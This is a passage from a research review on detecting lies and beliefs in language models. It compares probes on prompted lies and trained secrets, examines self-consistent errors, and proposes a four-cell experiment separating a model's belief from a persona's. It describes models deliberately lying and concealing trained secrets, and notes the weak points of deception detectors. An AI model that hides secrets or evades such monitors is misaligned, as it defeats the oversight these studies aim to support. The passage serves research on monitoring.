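The next table compares three detectors on lies a model was prompted to tell and on the trained secrets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5.

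| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes have an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained secrets, so they rank lies above honest answers about equally well. They differ in balanced accuracy because that depends on a threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Much of the first probe's apparent drop in performance therefore comes from a poorly calibrated threshold, although an AUROC of 0.75 is still weak.

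Cooney and colleagues also put the gender secret back into a system prompt for an untrained Qwen 3.5. The "Did you lie?" probe then reached 0.85, so training seems to have caused the drop in the probe's score. The probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions stayed at chance, which suggests it never worked on this kind of secret.

The tests on prompted lies covered 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All the detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. For example, the first probe in the table scored 0.64 on Qwen3-4B and 0.91 on the much larger GLM-5.1. The trend was loose, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested. Belief and fact coincide in these questions, so a probe that tracks fact rather than belief could show the same improvement. All thirteen models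 with trained secrets have 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether detection of such secrets improves with scale.

Labels based on written reasoning favour some detectors. A separate language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained secrets, partly because the researchers had kept only responses where the reasoning gave the secret away. A probe could also benefit if it detected that the tested model had just written about hiding something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that such labels count deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it, so a detector that found only the deception mentioned there would look perfect. Cooney and colleagues suggest that beliefs one method can reveal may also be easier for other methods to find.

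Asking the model about its secret in another conversation is an unreliable substitute. Llama 3.3 70B, which much of the probing research uses, gave answers confessing to each of four hidden behaviours on 7 or 8 of 40 questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. The two Qwen models did so on at most one question.

A model's belief may also change between the conversation used to label it and the one being tested. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of telling Gemini in a system prompt that it is Qwen, another company's model. It was very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. When the prompt was more obviously fictional, the sentence "You can stop roleplaying now" nearly always restored its usual identity. The paper suggests that the plausible prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, an experimenter who labelled "I am Qwen" a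 lie would wrongly count it as an error when a probe classified the statement as honest.

### Errors that a model repeats

Models also make mistakes that nobody trained into them. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) includes a test of rounding numbers that end in exactly .5. Python rounds these to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2, but a model may believe that Python always rounds them up. For 3.5, both rules give 4. The test has 150 numbers on which the rules disagree and 150 on which they agree, so an experimenter can check that a probe isn't just reacting to numbers ending in .5.

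Researchers can find such errors without a probe by asking the same question many times. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and fifteen sampled answers all match it in meaning. Among the Qwen and Llama models they tested, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

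They then trained probes (small neural networks rather than weighted sums) to separate correct answers from errors. On science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC was 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.79 for self-consistent ones. Across four models and two datasets, the AUROC for self-consistent errors ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, including when probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

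If the model believes its stable errors as firmly as its correct answers, a probe that tracks only belief should score 0.5 here, and one that tracks only fact should score 1. The results fall between the two, but this doesn't show that the probes partly tracked fact, because Tan and colleagues trained them on stable errors labelled as wrong. The probes could have used any difference between those errors and the correct answers, including a small difference in confidence. A fairer test would train a probe on ordinary facts, freeze it, and check whether it scores the model's stable errors as true.

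Fifteen identical answers also leave room for doubt. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers more likely. Suppose a model gives one short answer 80% of the time at the ordinary temperature of 1 and another 20% of the time. At 0.5, the first answer's share rises to

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

and the chance of getting it fifteen times in a row is 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 0.4. For this model, the test is thus about as lenient as drawing four matching answers at a temperature of 1 (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.4).

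Some repeated errors may not reflect a model's beliefs. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) gives examples where Mistral-7B answered wrongly in most of 30 attempts, but a probe picked out the correct answer that it occasionally gave. The model might have believed the correct answer and usually failed to produce it, or the probe might have tracked fact rather than belief. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter check, changing a number in a mathematics problem to see whether the model repeats its mistaken procedure. The model did so for only 95 of 579 wrong solutions, so most of the others were probably slips.

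An apparent error can also be a mistake in the answer key. When Cooney and colleagues had a model check another dataset that counts wrong answers given under pressure as lies, its assessment conflicted with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest responses. Experiments on stable errors are especially prone to this problem because they select questions on which the model's confident answer differs from the key.

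Some stable errors match popular opinion, such as rounding 2.5 up, which most people learn at school. But many seem to be peculiar to one model. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This suggests that most of the errors don't come from widespread misconceptions, although the overlap may also be low because the larger model knows more.

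Circularity is a problem here too, because the researchers identify the belief by the answer the model keeps giving, so a probe that predicts the model's next answer will match the label. In *Not One Belief*, the frozen probe's score followed the answer that the model kept, so the probe could have been tracking either belief or output. On new questions, the pattern held for only two of five models. To separate belief from output, an experimenter has to get the model to give a different answer, for example by having it play a programmer who knows Python's rule.

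### Calculations nobody has done

Few people could say whether 48,271 × 90,637 is 4,375,138,627 or 4,375,318,627. The two numbers have about the same size and the same last digit and digit sum, so the usual quick checks don't help. Burns wanted questions like this, on which people have no opinion, and here researchers can also get the right answer immediately from a computer.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried an easier version with three-digit sums. They gave 800 sums to Gemma 2 2B, which got about half of them wrong, and read its activations at the equals sign. In the later layers, one set of probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer, both with over 90% accuracy. Even if the second set's errors were all on sums the model got wrong, those probes would still have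 been right on about 80% of those sums.

A probe might achieve this by doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues tested this and found that probes could already read the digits of the two numbers at layer 5, with 88–100% accuracy, but could read the correct sum only in much later layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have found the sum at layer 5 too. Sun and colleagues conclude that the activations probably contain partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probes refine. A simple probe would be even less likely to work out the multiplication above by itself.

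This doesn't tell us which of the two digits the model believes, but the model's behaviour could provide evidence. Researchers could reverse the order of the numbers, or ask whether the total would exceed a certain budget, and count an answer as believed only if the model relied on it throughout. Items where that answer was correct would separate belief from human opinion but not from fact, while items where it was wrong would separate all three. Keeping only the correct answers would bring back the problem with von Klinski and colleagues' dataset.

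Even a large calculation doesn't rule out every rival feature, because a model could represent what a calculator would show, or what a reliable textbook would print, without believing either. When the model consistently gives a wrong answer, a probe for one of those features should follow the correct answer rather than the model's, if the model has computed the correct answer internally.

The greatest difficulty is choosing how hard to make the calculation. People can check three-digit sums, so those don't remove human opinion, but a model may be unable to multiply ten-digit numbers without writing down the steps. A probe may then only detect what the model has written, while a model that skips the steps may have no belief about the product. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a probe with a third category, "neither", alongside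 true and false, which would suit such cases. But to train it on calculations, researchers would first have to know which ones the model hadn't done, and they can't determine that from a wrong answer alone.

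## An experiment that would separate the three views

None of the experiments described so far varies the model's belief and the persona's belief independently while keeping everything else about a statement the same. A better experiment could combine parts of published ones to score the same sentence in four situations: when the model and the persona both believe it, when only the model does, when only the persona does, and when neither does. Nobody has run this experiment, so the results below are hypothetical unless they come from a named source.

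### One sentence in four cells

The experiment would mainly use 240 claims about minor events dated after the model's training data ends, half of them true. For example, one claim might be that a certain bridge reopened to trucks in March. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually held on to implanted claims of this kind when challenged, though before training they had often leaned towards one version. To cancel out that leaning, experimenters would train copy A of the model on documents in which the bridge reopened and copy B on documents in which it stayed closed. The copies would swap roles for half of the claims, so each would believe as many claims as it rejects.

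The documents also report the opinions of twelve fictional commentators, in pairs who disagree. In both copies, Ilse thinks the bridge reopened and Tomas thinks it didn't. A model that plays Ilse then has to recall her opinion from training, just as it recalls its own, and can't copy it from the prompt. Every claim appears in all four cells:

| | Playing Ilse, who accepts the claim | Playing Tomas, who rejects it |
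|---|---|---|
| Copy A, which believes the claim | Both believe it | Only the model believes it |
| Copy B, which rejects the claim | Only the persona believes it | Neither believes it |

The closest published design is by Sturgeon and colleagues, who crossed present-day truth with whether the persona accepts the sentence, but had to use different sentences in each cell. This experiment uses the same sentence in every cell, so neither its wording nor its truth can explain a difference between cells.

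Likelihood is harder to balance, because repeating a sentence in a copy's documents makes that copy assign it a higher probability. Copy B's documents should therefore quote the sentence "The bridge reopened in March" as often as copy A's do, but present it as a mistaken report. Experimenters should also measure the log probability of every reply. When von Klinski and colleagues measured it in their ordinary test, the honest reply was more likely than the false one in 83.1% of pairs, so a probe for likelihood alone would have done well.

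The documents would balance consensus by saying that most people share the model's view on half of the claims and dispute it on the rest. Separating compliance from agreement with Ilse requires different prompts, because a model told to answer as Ilse complies by agreeing with her. Some prompts would let the model choose its reply, and others would order a fixed "Yes" or "No" that matches Ilse's opinion half the time.

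Implanted beliefs about bridges may not work like beliefs about astronomy, so a second set of statements would use historical personas and the model's own stable errors. We can't move these statements between cells, so they would provide weaker evidence, but a result that held only for implanted claims would be of limited interest.

### Running it

1. **Fix the belief labels before training any probe.** Twenty sampled answers per question would be safer than von Klinski and colleagues' five, because an answer that the model gives 80% of the time would then pass in only about 1% of cases (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). The model should also use the belief in a related task, such as planning a truck's route, and keep it when challenged. Experimenters would label each persona's beliefs from answers in character. They would keep claims that the model gets wrong.
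2. **Separate the training and test data.** Probes would train on six commentators and half of the topics, and face only the other six commentators and the other topics in the test.
3. **Collect activations in three kinds of context.** These are conversations with no persona, with each prompted persona, and with one persona that the model has learned through character training. Both replies to a question would follow the same prompt, as in the shared-persona test. Experimenters would also score replies the model writes itself.
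4. **Train three kinds of probe with labels, then freeze them.** One learns from plain facts, one from the model's beliefs and one from the personas' beliefs.
5. **Read several layers** from early to late, and include negated versions of the claims to check coherence.
6. **Run control probes.** A probe with random weights shows what an arbitrary direction can achieve. A probe trained on shuffled labels has the same freedom to overfit as the real one. If it beats chance on new topics, information has leaked between the training and test data.

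### Working out the two effects

Suppose that the probe trained on the model's beliefs gives these average scores while the model plays commentators that the probe has never seen:

| | Persona accepts | Persona rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model believes | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Model rejects | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The belief effect is how much the score rises when the model believes the claim, averaged over the two columns. The persona effect is how much the score rises when the persona accepts the claim, averaged over the two rows. The interaction is how much more the persona's acceptance raises the score when the model believes the claim than when it doesn't.

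belief effect = ½[(0.9 − 0.3) + (0.7 − 0.1)] = 0.6

persona effect = ½[(0.9 − 0.7) + (0.3 − 0.1)] = 0.2

interaction = (0.9 − 0.7) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0

This probe responds three times as strongly to the model's belief as to the persona's. It scores a claim 0.7 if only the model believes it and 0.3 if only the persona does. The gap between these scores, here 0.4, always equals the belief effect minus the persona effect.

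The ratio of three to one depends on the scale. Before the squashing function, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 correspond to about 2.20, 0.85, -0.85 and -2.20. On that scale the effects are about 3.04 and 1.35, so the ratio is about 2.25 to one. Experimenters should choose the scale before they see the results.

Other probes would produce different patterns:

| What the probe follows | Both | Model only | Persona only | Neither | Belief effect | Persona effect | Interaction |
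|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the model's belief | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mostly the persona's belief | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Acceptance by both | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Agreement between the two | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The probe in the last row detects whether the persona agrees with the model, which is an exclusive-or like the one in the banana experiment. Anyone who looked only at the two main effects would conclude that the probe detected nothing.

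Four of Sturgeon and colleagues' categories fill the same cells, so we can try the calculation on real data. At layer 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, persona fine-tuning widened the gap between falsehoods the persona accepts and those it rejects by 1.60. The matching gap for truths fell by 0.32, from +0.24 to −0.08. The persona effect therefore rose by (1.60 − 0.32)/2 = 0.64, while the belief effect, calculated the same way, rose by only 0.03. All of the increase in the persona effect came from falsehoods, which an average over the two rows doesn't show. These numbers are only an illustration, because the accepted and rejected truths covered different topics and the probe transferred poorly to chat text at that layer.

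Training a persona can also change the direction a probe should use. Sturgeon and colleagues scored 14,400 statements with a frozen probe and a retrained one on two models, before and after persona fine-tuning. Switching to the retrained probe lowered the average score by 0.395, while switching to the fine-tuned model lowered it by 0.320, so the choice of probe mattered at least as much as the training. After the deeper character training, the old and new truth directions had an average cosine of only 0.40 at layer 56, and scores for modern truths that the persona would reject fell on the retrained probe but not on the frozen one. Experimenters would need to report scores from both probes and be cautious where the scores differ.

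### What label-free searches return

The experiment would next run CCS and similar methods on the same activations and count how often they find each feature. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues reported results from all 50 random starts of each method. They note that Burns and colleagues had reported only the start with the lowest loss, and a single start can't show how often CCS finds something else.

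CCS doesn't determine which end of a probe means "true", so experimenters have to choose. On claims where the model and the persona disagree, the persona's labels are the model's labels reversed. Choosing the end with better accuracy on those claims would therefore turn every probe for the persona's belief into a probe for the model's. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by choosing the end on topics where Alice answered correctly, then testing on companies. Experimenters can do the same here by choosing it on claims where the model and the persona agree.

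Experimenters could then assign each start to the model's belief, the persona's belief, consensus, likelihood or compliance, or to none if no match was close. If 20 of 50 starts returned the model's belief, the estimated share would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. New starts on the same data only show how much the result depends on the start, so experimenters should also repeat the search on fresh samples of claims. Fresh samples matter most for PCA, which gives nearly the same answer every time on the same data.

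### How much persona it takes to displace the model's belief

A search might return the model's belief when a prompt mentions Ilse's opinion only briefly, and Ilse's when the prompt emphasizes it heavily. Experimenters can find where the result switches by increasing the emphasis gradually. Farquhar and colleagues did this with Alice's opinion by adding sentences, from "Alice thinks it is positive" to "She says definitely positive".

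Sturgeon and colleagues did something similar with biographical facts. Going from 10 facts to 32 raised the share of identity questions the model answered in character from 25% to 50%, but the gap in probe scores at layer 30 stayed at +0.88. This suggests that the probe scores and the in-character answers measure different things.

In the proposed experiment, *D* would be the average score on claims that only the model believes minus the average score on claims that only the persona believes. A positive *D* means that the probe favours the model's belief. Suppose it changes as follows:

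| Sentences stating the persona's outlook | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* for the probe | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Answers that match the persona | 2% | 55% | 80% | 95% | 98% |

The probe's score is 0.3 at two sentences and −0.1 at four. A straight line between them crosses zero at 2 + 2 × (0.3/0.4) = 3.5 sentences, which is the displacement point for this probe. The share of answers that match the persona passes 50% after about one sentence, so between there and 3.5 sentences the model mostly gives the persona's answer while the probe's score is still positive, indicating the model's own answer. If both shifts happened at the same point, the probe could simply be tracking the output.

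The added sentences shouldn't contain the claim the probe will score, because the probe could then just detect matching words, as it could have with Alice's opinion. The prompt could instead say that Ilse trusts the bridge's engineers, and the claim could be about trucks. For comparison, experimenters would also test neutral text of the same length and another commentator's opinions. These comparisons are needed because even facts about the wrong people had a large effect on Llama in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment.

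### Changing the activations inside and outside the role

The last measurement tests whether the model uses these directions. Experimenters would change the activations along the belief direction in one run and along the persona direction in another. In each run, they would ask the model three questions about the bridge: one with no persona, one to answer in character as Ilse, and then a serious one to answer with the role set aside, such as whether a real driver could cross today.

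If the model represents its own belief separately, changing the belief direction should alter the first and third answers but not Ilse's opinion, and changing the persona direction should alter only her opinion. Steele and colleagues' separate routers for belief and reality are a partial precedent, but their models only described a character and never spoke as one.

Lampinen and colleagues found that the same change can have opposite effects in different contexts. They tested a direction that, in simple prompts, made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to everything. Its effect on questions about consciousness was similar with an empty prompt and within the full conversation, but its effect on questions about chakras reversed in the conversation. An experimenter who tested a direction only outside the role could therefore predict the wrong change inside it. The "yes" bias is also a reason to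 use equal numbers of questions whose correct answers are "yes" and "no".

The experiment also has to change the activations before the model answers. Lampinen and colleagues mostly read activations after the answer, and they point out that it is hard to test what these later activations cause.

The right strength is hard to find. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) mentions a pilot in which adding a dishonesty direction to honest models had negligible or inconsistent effects across architectures. Experimenters should try a range of strengths, in multiples of the average size of the activations in that layer, and compare the effect at each strength with that of random directions of the same length. If only one strength works, or if random directions have the same effect, the change may just be disrupting the model.

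A real effect may be too small to change an answer. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along truth directions for single domains, the effect was minimal on questions where the model favoured the wrong answer. The effect was largest where the model was already most confident in the right answer, but even there it raised the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by only about 0.10. If those were the only two possible answers, that would raise the probability of the right one from 90% to about 91%. The proposed experiment should therefore record probabilities as well as changed answers.

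Finally, a result on one model may not hold on another. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), steering towards different reasoning personas raised accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points in three of four models. In the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 38.5%.

### Sample size, layers and access

With *n* claims per cell and a standard deviation of σ within each cell, the standard error of either effect is about σ/√*n*. If σ is 0.25 and each cell has 240 claims, the standard error is 0.016, which is small compared with a persona effect of 0.2. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded about 9% of their questions after human review, so experimenters should start with more claims than they need.

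Adding personas would improve precision more than adding claims. Suppose the persona effect varies between personas with a standard deviation of 0.15. With six test personas, the standard error is 0.15/√6 ≈ 0.06 however many claims there are. That is small enough to detect an effect of 0.2 but not one of 0.05. Real personas may vary more. After 32 biographical facts, the gap Sturgeon and colleagues measured on Llama ranged from +0.26 for Richard Nixon to +1.24 for a 1930s radio engineer, and on Qwen 3 8B it ranged from −1.55 to +4.03.

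Experimenters should choose the main layer using only the training personas, then report every layer they read. Otherwise they could pick whichever layer supports their view. With 80 independent layers and no real effect, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 98%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but the problem remains. Automatic rules can also choose a poor layer. Von Klinski and colleagues took the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data. For Goldowsky-Dill RepE this was layer 4, where the probe reached only 0.645 on the ordinary test, compared with 0.862 at layer 22.

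Outside researchers need open weights for this experiment, because they can't read or change activations, or train two copies, through an ordinary chat service. Developers could run it on their own closed models. Von Klinski and colleagues stopped at 70 billion parameters for lack of computing power, so their findings may not hold for the largest models. Experimenters should use at least three model families, because results can vary widely between them. Under the shared persona, the score of one earlier probe, Zou RepE, dropped from 0.921 to 0.824 on Llama but from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3.

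### What each view predicts

The view that searches find whatever is most prominent is mainly about methods that don't use labels. Even if it is true, a probe trained with labels could track the model's belief perfectly, so some of the view's entries are blank.

| Measurement | The model's own belief can be singled out | Searches find whatever is most prominent | Belief belongs to the persona and context |
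|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled belief probe in new roles | Large belief effect, small persona effect | No prediction | Large persona effect, small belief effect |
| The same probe on new topics | Still follows the model's belief | No prediction | Follows whoever is speaking |
| Label-free search, 50 starts | The model's belief is one of a few features found | Results change with whichever feature varies most | The current speaker's belief is the usual result |
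| Strength needed to displace the model's belief | Probe outlasts the change in answers | Label-free probes switch once the persona's view varies more | Probe and answers switch together |
| Changing the belief direction | Alters answers outside the role, not the persona's opinion | No prediction | Alters the answers of whoever is speaking |
| Changing the persona direction | Alters only the persona's opinion | No prediction | No separate direction with this effect |
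| Strongest evidence against the view | In new roles, no layer has a belief effect larger than the persona effect | Most starts return the model's belief even when the persona's varies more | The belief effect stays large in new roles, and the two directions alter different answers |

The result in the last row counts as evidence against singling out belief only if the labelled probe has succeeded outside the role. If the probe also fails on ordinary conversations, it is faulty, and its result in the role is not evidence about belief. The comparison with a retrained probe matters for the same reason.

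### Results that would leave the matter open

The model's belief might be stable but not salient. A probe trained with labels would detect it in every role, but a label-free search would find it from hardly any starting point. Burns would be right that the model has its own belief and that its activations reveal it, and Farquhar and colleagues would be right that searching without labels doesn't find it. Researchers could monitor the model on topics where they have labels, but they couldn't recover its beliefs about questions that nobody can answer.

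A probe might also read Ilse's opinion as easily as the model's own in every context, even when the prompt didn't mention her. This would show a shared store with many entries. Only the causal test could then show that one entry was special, for instance because it alone affected serious answers once the model stopped playing the role.

If a direction were easy to read but changing it had no effect, the model might not use it, or it might use several copies of the same information, so that the others still determine the answer when one is changed. Experimenters could change more directions at once, but that would also make side effects more likely.

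The prompted and trained personas might give different results. If a belief remains under prompting but disappears after character training, training may have replaced the assistant's belief, which would make the labels from step 1 out of date. To check this, experimenters could ask the trained model the questions again without its persona prompt. If it consistently gave Ilse's answers and relied on them in other tasks, Ilse would have become its default persona, and the experiment would no longer have two believers to compare.
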